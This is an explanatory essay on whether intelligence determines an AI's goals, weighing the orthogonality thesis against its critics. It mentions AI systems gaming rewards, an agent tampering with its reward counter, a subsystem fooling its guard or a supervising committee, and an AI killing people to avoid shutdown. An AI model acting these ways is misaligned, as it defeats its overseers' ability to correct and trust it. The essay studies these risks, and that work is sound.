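# Does intelligence determine what a system wants? Human analogies and the prediction of AI goals

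## The argument and its terms: intelligence, goals and behaviour

Predicting the goals of an artificial intelligence (AI) means trying to work out what it will aim to bring about, before it acts and often before anyone has built it. One common method is analogy with people. Humans fear death, chase status and tire of pointless work, so people might expect the same of a machine as clever as a person, or expect a much cleverer machine to at least notice when its goal was silly. Critics call this anthropomorphism, which means expecting human motives or reactions in a system without grounds. A harmless everyday example is a driver complaining that the car didn't want to start.

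According to a well-known argument, the analogy fails for AI in general:

1. Intelligence is all that an AI and a human being need have in common.
2. Intelligence does not fix final goals, the things a system pursues for their own sake.
3. So human goals are no guide to an AI's goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends both premises in his influential paper *The Superintelligent Will*. He asks readers to picture the space of all possible minds, with every human mind in one small cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains would look much the same under a microscope, and their minds are close together in that space. An AI could be almost anywhere in it. Bostrom imagines one whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He states the second premise as a claim about what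 is possible and calls it the orthogonality thesis. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, dispute premise 1 for today's AI assistants. In their view, these assistants learn from human writing to simulate the kinds of people who appear in it. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, disputes premise 2 because he thinks that knowledge and values evolved together in living things and that language models absorb them together from text.

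A reader who accepts both premises still has reason to doubt the conclusion, because "need have in common" and "does not fix" concern what is possible, while the conclusion concerns what to expect. A person's height, for example, does not fix their weight but does help predict it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on this shift from possibility to likelihood. A writer may mean that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but readers may think the claim is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. This stronger claim does bear on prediction. One version of it, probabilistic orthogonality, is that among the systems people actually build, knowing a system's intelligence reveals little about its goals.

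Premise 1 is also too weak to support the conclusion, because a particular AI might share more with humans than intelligence, even though an AI need not. Bostrom writes that a digital mind made by copying a human brain in fine detail might inherit the motives of the person copied. The argument therefore applies to a given AI only if that AI shares nothing with humans besides intelligence that affects its goals, and finding that out requires looking at how its developers made it.

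### How a language model is built

The AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Software then picks one of the more likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

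Developers build such a model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they have the network predict how each document continues in an enormous collection of mostly human text (books, news articles, computer code, web forum conversations). After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next would have received a higher probability.

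The score that drives these shifts is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true continuation. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains this choice with a predictor that gives one possibility an 80 per cent chance. If developers rewarded the predictor with the bare probability it had placed on the right answer, reporting 80 and 20 per cent would score 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. Claiming certainty would score 0.8, so training would produce overconfidence. Under the logarithm, the honest report averages about −0.50 and a claim of 99 per cent about −0.93, where numbers nearer zero are better. The honest report scores better because the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes.

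Predicting text well requires many other skills. Marks and colleagues point out that a model needs some grasp of how multiplication works to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, and needs to know the rules of chess to continue the record of a game. They also give the example of a story in which Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been after the same job for months. Continuing that story well requires keeping track of what Linda believes and what David wants. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a model learns to simulate in this way.

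Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues documents. It can already act as a crude assistant if the document looks like a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, because the most likely continuation is then a helpful reply. In one early set-up, researchers placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's question to produce this effect.

Next, in post-training, developers run the model on many such dialogues, and on tasks, and adjust its internal numbers so that the responses they prefer become more likely. They use examples of good answers and rewards to strengthen what is accurate and helpful and weaken what is false or harmful. *The persona selection model*, a plain-language summary from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes post-training as refining an assistant character that was already human-like. The company is less confident that this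 will remain a good description. The amount of post-training grew substantially during 2025, and the company expects it to keep growing. A model with more post-training may behave less like a character from the text it first learned from.

Anthropic still acts on the idea. Its constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave, uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom". One reason Anthropic gives is that it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default. That is a developer's expectation about its own product, and a model can use human concepts without having human motives, since learning to predict that David wants the job is different from wanting it. But every language model is trained on detailed descriptions of human motives, so we can't simply assume that intelligence is all these systems share with people.

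### What counts as intelligence

In this argument, Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whatever the ends may be. Computer scientists tend to use the word in much the same way. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on more than seventy definitions and defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

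On this reading, intelligence is a kind of work that very different machinery can do. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles both turn other forms of energy into motion, but have little else in common. The supplement on prediction and steering applies the comparison to minds. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than nearly any individual, and the chess program Stockfish steers a game towards checkmate better than any human player, though neither resembles a brain inside. This lends some support to premise 1, because if intelligence is defined by the work done, an observer who learns that a system is intelligent learns very little about what else is inside it.

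Intelligence is also something that humans and AI systems share only loosely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that beings can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, because any way of weighting the many possible goals and environments into one number will be arbitrary. They expect AI to combine superhuman performance in some areas with blunders that few humans would make, sometimes within the same area. Language models can beat the average person on an IQ test, but that doesn't show they would beat the average person at everything that IQ scores correlate with in people. Experimenters who ask whether "more intelligent" models have different values therefore measure capability, meaning performance on a set of tasks, as an imperfect proxy for intelligence.

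In everyday usage, "intelligence" means more than planning skill. Many people would hesitate to call a man intelligent if he devoted his life to counting sand, however efficiently he did it. If the definition included wisdom, or insight into what is worth doing, Premise 2 would be false, since no system with a worthless goal could count as intelligent. But a machine with such a goal could still out-plan everyone who tried to stop it, and people would need another word for that ability.

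Bostrom's reason for keeping to the narrow sense of intelligence is roughly that it is the most useful one for predicting what a system would do. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with an ordinary concern for his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on some other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replies that it may be, but the man might plan flawlessly around his odd preference, and in that case he would be fully intelligent in the narrow sense.

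*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) draws the same distinction by contrasting intelligence, the ability to optimise for a given goal, with wisdom, the ability to judge whether the goal is worth the effort. The paper argues against the view that wisdom is simply intelligence with more computing power and better data, and notes that if intelligence did imply wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false.

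Some of the disagreement about definitions is substantive. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that any goal can go with instrumental intelligence, the ability to serve a given goal. But they point out that writers who warn of superintelligence usually describe a system that outdoes humans in virtually every domain, and humans can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. If premise 2 is about this wider ability, general intelligence, it becomes the much stronger claim that a being with a superb capacity to think about its goals could still end up with any goal. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, doubts that general intelligence includes anything beyond instrumental intelligence. He cannot find an aspect of intelligence that does not serve some goal, and he proposes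 to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone identifies one.

Motivation raises a similar problem of definition. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, complain that researchers often conflate "human intelligence" with human psychology in general. They add that many scientists now regard motivation as integral to intelligence, whereas in advanced AI systems the user or the trainer supplies it. If the definition of intelligence includes motives, "intelligence is all they share" is no longer a modest claim, because a machine with the human kind of intelligence would also have human motives.

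The narrow definition is better for the present question because it leaves open whether good planners also tend to be wise, reflective or kind. A definition that included those qualities would settle the question in advance. The narrow definition does require care, because calling an AI "very intelligent" in this sense implies nothing about whether it would recognise a bad goal as bad.

### Goals, behaviour and expected utility

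A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with a final goal. The same activity can be either. In an example from *Orthogonality*, another supplement to the Yudkowsky and Soares book, one person learns carpentry because they need a table, and a neighbour learns it because they enjoy it. Both do the same work, and their behaviour differs only when circumstances change, such as when a shop starts selling cheap tables.

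Behaviour is what a system does, such as the moves it makes, the text it produces or the machine it switches on. Many systems, including people, may have no single final goal behind their behaviour, so "values" is the safer word for what they favour across their choices, whether or not it adds up to one goal. Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for such a pattern of choices and implies nothing about feelings.

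Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a standard way to take behaviour apart. An ideal agent looks at each action *a* open to it and works out the expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* given action *a*, U(*o*) measures how much the agent favours that outcome, and Σ means adding up their products over all possible outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

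Intelligence, goals and circumstances enter this calculation in different places. Intelligence improves P, since a better predictor has more accurate probabilities, and it improves the search for actions, since a better planner thinks of options that others miss. The goal is U. Circumstances determine which actions are available.

P can be checked against reality in a way that U cannot, and this difference matters a great deal for prediction. It means that two excellent predictors with the same information will come to expect much the same things, so two generals on opposite sides of a war can agree about the terrain, the weather and the likely result of a night attack, and still use their skill for opposite ends. The supplement on prediction and steering supports this with a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, any agent that pursues some outcomes over others either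 wastes resources or behaves as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, and the theorem puts no limit on what the utility function favours.

The formula describes an ideal. People often do not choose this way, and Müller and Cannon remark that the theory is of little use for predicting human behaviour. Real AI systems also do not have separate parts for prediction and goals. A scientist who wants a better prediction has to plan experiments, and planning already involves pursuing a goal. A language model contains no line of code where an engineer could find U.

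Heylighen objects, more basically, that decision theory assumes from the outset that knowledge and values are separate. He is right about the formula. Its inventors designed it to accept any utility function, so it isn't evidence that real minds allow every combination of knowledge and values. The formula is useful for separating the different reasons why two systems might behave differently, as a small example shows.

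### The wire example

Two agents share a workshop. One wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as many staples as possible, so U is the number of clips for the first and the number of staples for the second. Each agent may use one machine, once. Machine 3 is in a back room, and only an agent that plans well enough to look for it will find it. It makes only pieces of wire, each of which can be bent into one clip or one staple.

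| Choice | Clips, if the agent makes clips | Staples, if the agent makes staples |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Machine 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Machine 3, then bend the wire | 12 | 12 |

Suppose first that the clip-maker and the staple-maker are both poor planners who know only of machines 1 and 2. The clip-maker compares 10 with 2 and takes machine 1, while the staple-maker compares 1 with 9 and takes machine 2, so their different goals lead them to different choices.

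If both were good planners, the clip-maker would find machine 3 and choose it because it prefers 12 clips to 10. The staple-maker would choose the same machine because it prefers 12 staples to 9. Both would walk to the back room, start the machine and collect the same 12 pieces of wire, which one would bend into clips and the other into staples. Better planning would change what each of them does and make them act alike for most of the job, but it wouldn't change which product each one wants.

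Prediction matters as well as discovery. If both agents have found machine 3 but give it only an 80 per cent chance of working, and a broken machine yields nothing, its expected yield is 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. That is more than the staple-maker's 9 but less than the clip-maker's 10, so only the staple-maker switches, even though their beliefs are identical. The clip-maker would switch only if the probability were above 10/12, about 83 per cent, while the staple-maker's threshold is 75 per cent. If the machine is in fact reliable, better predictors will both come to trust it and will again make the same choice.

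The agreement also depends on the workshop. If the back room is locked, two brilliant planners go back to machines 1 and 2, just as the poor planners did. A third agent that wants only silence will leave all the machines off, however well it plans. Clip-makers and staple-makers share wire as a sub-goal because both products can be made from it. Whether anything is a sub-goal of nearly all goals is a separate dispute. The usual candidate is power, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is such a sub-goal, but suggests that the claim may be of limited help with prediction.

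An observer who sees only which machine each agent starts can tell what the two poor planners want, but the good planners look identical until they have the wire. An observer who had known the clip-maker from the start and saw it give up the clip machine for a pile of plain wire might easily conclude that it no longer cared about clips.

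## The orthogonality thesis and the arguments for it

Bostrom states the thesis this way: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, like the two axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, each point pairs a level of intelligence with a goal, and Bostrom claims that an agent could exist at more or less any point. The graph is only an illustration because, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out, goals have no natural order, so nobody could say whether counting sand belongs above or below curing malaria.

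Bostrom adds three caveats. First, a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motives, because these take up memory. Second, a system may not have a goal unless the goal is connected to the machinery that makes its decisions, and this connection takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A sentence about world peace in a file that no program opens, for example, is not a goal. Third, an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might soon make itself less intelligent.

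The caveats about memory and decision-making mostly affect simple systems, such as a thermostat, which can't aim at a just society. For very intelligent systems, the only real exception is the mind that wants to be stupid, though Armstrong adds a few similar ones in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He worked with Bostrom at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes from it all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who would like the agent to be less efficient. He also excludes goals that would take five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to consult. He doesn't exclude impossible goals, since an agent could spend its life trying to disprove a law of logic.

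None of these exceptions is a reason to expect a clever machine to give up a silly goal. A goal such as counting sand is easy to describe and has nothing to do with how intelligent the machine is.

### Hume, and a man who ignores Tuesdays

One objection to the thesis is that a very intelligent AI might learn what is worth doing, and that this knowledge might move it to act. Bostrom's reply begins with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that belief alone cannot motivate anyone and that action also requires a desire. For example, two people may both see that it is sunny, but one goes out because she likes the warmth while the other stays in to avoid sunburn. On Hume's view, an agent could keep gaining true beliefs forever, even about what is good, without gaining a new motive from them.

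Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, translates this into questions that a computer might answer. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce the most?" are both questions of fact. A machine can answer the second question and carry out that plan without considering whether paperclips matter.

If Hume is right, beliefs alone can't give a machine goals, but intelligence and goals may still be connected in other ways. The process that gives a machine its knowledge might also give it certain desires, which is roughly what Heylighen thinks happens when a language model learns from human text. Hume's theory doesn't rule this out, because it is about what beliefs can do in a mind that already has them. Philosophers still disagree about whether the theory is true.

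Bostrom therefore describes three ways in which the thesis could survive even if some beliefs motivate agents by themselves. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs, as a smoker's craving can override her belief that she ought to stop. An agent might also become extremely intelligent without forming the beliefs that motivate. Or engineers might build a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire, and a theory about beliefs and desires wouldn't apply to it.

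Bostrom presents these as possibilities and doesn't argue that any of them is likely. The overriding desire would have to remain dominant as the agent learned more. An agent without the motivating beliefs is harder to imagine if it has read a great deal of human argument about right and wrong, although learning what people call wrong is different from believing that it is wrong. The example of the alien system comes close to assuming the conclusion, because Bostrom says the system would support the thesis if engineers could make it pursue any given final goal, and whether they could is what is in dispute. He does show that refuting Hume would not be enough to refute the thesis.

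Another objection is that some philosophers count an agent as rational only if its aims are reasonable, and in that sense a perfectly rational agent could not want just anything. Bostrom responds with Parfit's example of a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference, who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Even if the man is irrational, he is no counterexample to the thesis, which is about intelligence in the narrow sense. Bostrom argues similarly that even if every fully rational agent would see the moral truth and act on it, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever else that takes.

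The example shows that we can describe such a man coherently, but he is an awkward model for an AI because his preferences change during the week. On Monday he would accept agony on Tuesday to avoid a pinprick on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone and would pay almost anything to reverse the choice. A trader who knew this could take his money every week unless he locked it away in advance. The clip-maker in the workshop is a simpler model because its goal is the same every day.

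### Armstrong's argument from construction

Hume and Parfit help to answer objections to the thesis, but Armstrong wants to support it directly. He leaves moral philosophy aside, because nobody can currently settle its disputes by experiment, and asks what motives people could program into an AI. His argument deals first with agents that could exist, then with human-level AIs that people could build, and finally with superhuman AIs.

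He begins with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI receives observations and a numerical reward, and treats every computer program that could have produced them as a hypothesis about its surroundings. A program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a ten-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a twenty-bit one. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all these programs. The designer can choose any reward, such as the number of clips or the number of staples, without changing the rest of the formula. In theory, no other agent is better at collecting rewards, up to a finite constant, whatever the rewards are for.

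However, no computer can run AIXI, because it would need infinite computation. Pursuing a reward is also different from pursuing clips. According to Arbital, a computable variant called AIXI-tl can only care about its own sensory data, and it would be hard to make it care about something in the outside world, such as creating huge diamonds. If the reward came from an electronic clip counter, tampering with the counter would serve such an agent as well as making clips. AIXI can have any reward signal as its goal, but that doesn't cover every possible goal.

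Armstrong extends the argument from AIXI to physically possible machines by imagining a similar super-agent that is asked to design an ordinary AI to serve its goal in our world. The super-agent could never exist, but if it would succeed, the AI it designed could exist. Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that, for some goal G, even this designer would fail. They must also believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a powerful motive would fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal. He thinks these claims are extraordinarily strong.

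But the argument depends on the designer producing an AI that has G as a final goal. A super-agent that wants clips will look for whatever machine makes the most clips, and that machine might make them only because it wants to please its owner. People working towards G for a prize or under threat would also have it only as an instrumental goal. Armstrong partly avoids this objection by defining goals through behaviour. In his informal definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a system that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but people who make clips under threat would still fail the test, because they would stop if the threat were removed.

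In the second step, Armstrong assumes that people can build human-level AI and considers which goals they could give it. If a program has a separate utility function, like U in the formula for expected utility, a programmer can easily replace it with another. Armstrong concedes that neural networks and human beings have no such part, so he looks for arguments that don't need one. He first points to the variety of human motives, including those of religious saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants". He argues that if even one person has ever had a certain goal, engineers could build an AI with a similar goal, by copying that person's brain if necessary.

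Armstrong then tries to extend the range beyond human motives. Threatening someone with a gun can make them do almost anything without changing how intelligent they are. He proposes building both the threat and its target into a single program. One part would be highly capable, with its own survival as its main goal. The other could be quite simple, since it would only have to measure progress towards G and punish or erase the capable part if there was too little. Seen from outside, the whole program would pursue G.

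This design has the same weakness as AIXI with its clip counter. Instead of working towards G, the capable part may survive more easily by fooling its guard. Armstrong expects that a part resembling a human would soon adopt G as its own, much as some hostages come to side with their captors. But that is a guess about minds like ours, and the argument should cover other kinds of mind as well. The design also works only for goals that a program can measure.

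Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, provides some evidence for the orthogonality thesis from real machines. Dung observes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that engineers can train a system to maximise almost any reward very well, as long as the rewards are not too rare. Even large, sophisticated models will learn to maximise something as simple as the score in a video game. Some game-playing systems have found flaws in the scoring and skilfully gone round in circles collecting points, which served no useful purpose. In these games, at least, greater skill did not lead the systems to pursue more sensible goals.

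Dung leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce the ability to solve many kinds of complex real-world problems. A machine rewarded only for going in circles would have little reason to learn chemistry. If only certain rewards lead to general ability, then a machine's general ability is evidence about its rewards, and so indirectly about its goals.

Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at the third step, superhuman AI. An objector might grant that engineers could build a human-level clip-maker, but argue that whatever process made it far more intelligent would also change what it wanted. Armstrong considers two versions of this objection. According to "incompleteness", no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. According to "convergence", all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, smaller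 than the set humans already have.

Armstrong finds convergence very unlikely. A builder who wanted goal G, and suspected that machines drift away from it as they improve, would do everything possible to prevent the drift. For convergence to hold, nearly all such builders would have to fail. He also asks why mistakes in the building process should narrow the range of goals, when they might just as easily widen it. He admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker, and that incompleteness alone would contradict the thesis.

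His most interesting argument concerns oracles, superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world, such as what would happen if a government adopted some policy. If people could build an oracle, they could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and take the one that best served G, so the combination would be a superintelligent system with that goal. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could not have G must therefore think oracles are impossible.

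The wire example from the previous section shows a gap in this argument. A clip-maker that knows only about machines 1 and 2 will ask the oracle only about those, and even with perfect answers it will make 10 clips when it could have made 12. It needs to ask which action would make the most clips, and the oracle then has to search for plans as well as predict their results. Armstrong must assume that the oracle would search equally well whatever the goal. This seems plausible, since people can make plans for ends they don't share.

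He also suggests having a committee of human-level AIs supervise the superintelligence and check its actions against G. He accepts that this wouldn't work if the superintelligence could trick any committee.

Armstrong writes that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents that people could build, though they make it more likely. He makes the weaker claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. In the online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he made the stronger claim that if people could build human-level AIs at all, they could build them with more or less any final goal.

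### Possible, no harder to build, or independent

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least three different claims. The most modest is that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The arguments above make a good case for it, despite their gaps. To refute it, a critic would have to name some manageable goal and explain why no intelligent agent could have it.

A stronger claim, close to Arbital's "strong form" of the thesis, is that agents with strange goals are no harder to build than others. If aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason in the same way, so it could keep wanting them without being inefficient or overlooking anything.

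The aliens' offer shows that paperclips are no harder to think about than other things, but engineers would also have to give the machine that goal. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI that counts sand than one with human-like values. He adds that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or one that respected humans.

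In comments on the Arbital entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questions even the part about thinking. He suggests that agents with more complex goals might have to do slightly more work, or that systems interested only in expanding their own influence might have an advantage. If so, he expects human values to be at a greater disadvantage than paperclips. But a small disadvantage might not matter much. He imagines two projects competing to take over the world. The more productive one wins, but luck commonly doubles or halves a project's productivity. A project that was 5 per cent less productive would still have about a 48 per cent chance of winning.

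The boldest claim is probabilistic orthogonality, which concerns the systems that people actually build. In its exact form it is an equation:

P(goal | intelligence) = P(goal)

The left side is the probability that a system has a particular goal given its level of intelligence, and the right side is the probability that it has that goal when its intelligence is unknown. If the two are equal for every goal and every level of intelligence, an observer learns nothing about what a system wants by measuring its intelligence.

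The claim that every combination is possible does not imply the equation. Suppose two companies have built 200 machines between them. One makes only clip-makers and the other only staple-makers, but the staple company has more money to spend on planning software.

| | Clip-makers | Staple-makers |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planners | 50 | 50 |
| Good planners | 2 | 98 |

All four combinations of skill and goal exist, so they are all possible. Of the 200 machines, 52 are clip-makers, so the probability that a machine picked at random wants clips is 26 per cent. For a good planner it is only 2 per cent. Planning skill didn't make these machines want staples, but it would be a very good clue to a machine's goal for someone who didn't know which company had built it. Someone who did know would learn nothing more about the goal from the machine's skill.

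Bostrom's caveats mean the equation can't hold exactly across all systems. If very simple machines can't have very complex goals, learning that a machine is very simple rules out some goals. The equation might still be roughly true among highly capable systems, but neither Bostrom's argument nor Armstrong's shows that it is.

Even if intelligence and goals were statistically independent, AI goals could be easy to predict. If every company built only staple-makers, the probability of wanting staples would be 100 per cent at every level of intelligence, and anyone could say what the next machine would want. In the discussion under *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, one commenter borrows a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. People could in principle give cars any goals, but that has almost no bearing on the goals that real cars will have.

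### The charge that writers slide between the claims

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses advocates of AI safety of a "motte and bailey" argument, which means defending a modest claim when challenged but otherwise relying on a stronger one. Here the modest claim is the one about possibility, and the stronger one is probabilistic orthogonality. Some people then reason that because most possible goals would be disastrous for humanity, an AI will almost certainly have a disastrous one. This treats building an AI as if it were drawing a goal at random, which is not how developers work.

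The author partly blames the name, since "orthogonal" can also mean "uncorrelated" in statistics. In an informal poll about what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the author reworded the question, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, and the rewording seems to have changed the result.

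The original papers give the charge some support. Bostrom says the thesis implies "the independence of intelligence and final goals." Armstrong opens with a list of scientists whose ethics ranged from very humanitarian (Darwin) to vindictive (Newton). The list is slight evidence of how intelligence and ethics are related in real people, but the claim he goes on to defend is about which agents are possible. He also acknowledges, however, that a particular team will build the first AIs, using particular methods, and will probably aim at a narrow range of goals. For designers, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

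Defenders reply that the thesis was only meant as this kind of warning. One commenter on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says that the modest claim is the real thesis, and that showing that AI is hard to make safe takes other arguments. Another says that the thesis is useful against the common intuition that a sufficiently intelligent AI would be benevolent by default. Armstrong similarly wrote, in a note at the top of the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, that he was arguing against the instinct that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". He would count the paper a success if it forced people who believed this to give arguments for it. Some people do believe this. Armstrong mentions A. Kornai, who takes seriously the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being.

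The thesis answers that instinct, but it doesn't take the argument much further. Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan a list of premises in the case for AI danger, starting with orthogonality, and asked which he rejected. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". To show that the danger was serious, Yudkowsky still needed his other premises, including that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to take resources from people, and that AIs might become much more capable very quickly.

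Dung, who defends the thesis, notes that it is strictly compatible with the view that a superintelligence would very probably be moral. Tarsney is also cautious, concluding only that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, people shouldn't be extremely confident in advance that a particular agent won't, however intelligent it is.

The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts what it calls logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible in principle. It rejects empirical orthogonality, the claim that such a goal would be likely to survive realistic training, self-modification and competition with other systems.

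## Arguments that intelligence limits or shapes goals

Critics of the orthogonality thesis give several reasons why a machine's intelligence might limit its goals or change them over time. The most hopeful is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is right and do it. Other critics point to how concepts change with learning, how engineers build AI systems, or how competition affects them. If these other critics are right, some goals would be less stable or less likely, but that is no reason to expect machines to be kind to people.

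### Moral insight

Häggström identifies three assumptions that the hopeful argument needs. Moral questions must have objectively true answers (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to find those answers, and knowing them must move the agent to act on them (moral internalism). He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If all three assumptions hold, a paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would give up making paperclips, unless making them happened to be morally required.

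Müller and Cannon dispute the standard argument that AI might wipe out humanity, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to escape human control, but that the orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

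Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, far better version of the Go program AlphaGo. Writers who worry about AI expect such a program to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, because a program that can think beyond the board about off switches should also be able to examine its own goal. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

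Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could think about its goal, but disagrees about what would happen next. A paperclip maximiser needs a standard to compare making paperclips with, say, protecting ecosystems, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. It would choose whichever goal leads to more of them, which is nearly always the goal it already has. There are odd exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser became an environmentalist, and offer to look after a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it did. The maximiser would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

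Häggström gives a similar answer about the Go program. Intelligence helps an agent to reject false claims as well as accept true ones, so a cleverer agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins" for this program, and killing everyone wouldn't change the number of wins, then the claim that killing everyone is bad is false, and intelligence would help the program reject it. He admits that his defence is partly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent machine can keep a goal like making paperclips, which anyone who accepts the Tall Order denies.

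So a lot depends on how plausible the Tall Order is. Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

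Dung also argues that even a strong form of internalism would not make a superintelligence safe. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't sincerely making moral judgements, perhaps because she doesn't fully mean the words she uses. They would say the same of a machine that announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but describing the machine this way wouldn't stop it. I find no good answer to this in the opposing literature.

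The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, makes a more modest version of the argument. He suggests that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice other features of the world may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, very capable machines will usually understand morality well. Dung replies that a system can understand morality without being motivated to act on it.

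*Against Coercion* (2026) calls the hopeful view "natural alignment", and suggests that people and AI have a decent chance of agreeing on moral truths if those truths are real in the way mathematical truths are. But it notes that people can break moral laws, unlike physical ones, and that praise and blame make sense only because they can. This is a problem for the hopeful view, because an agent that can knowingly break a moral law doesn't become good just by learning it. Acting on the moral truth might also be bad for humans. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the right thing to do is maximise pleasure. A perfectly moral machine might then turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram.

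In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) suggests how a machine could arrive at ethics without starting from moral facts. He begins by pointing out that the goal "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that could never hold paper because the machine has used up all the paper and all the people. Nobody could program every answer in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

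The idea that a machine could learn better final goals faces a puzzle that Petersen traces to Hume. Learning needs a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the machine used to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen answers that coherence, the fit among an agent's aims and beliefs, can guide the agent without being one of its aims. When Scrooge comes to prefer warmth to money, he seems to have found a better goal, rather than just a better means to the goal he always had.

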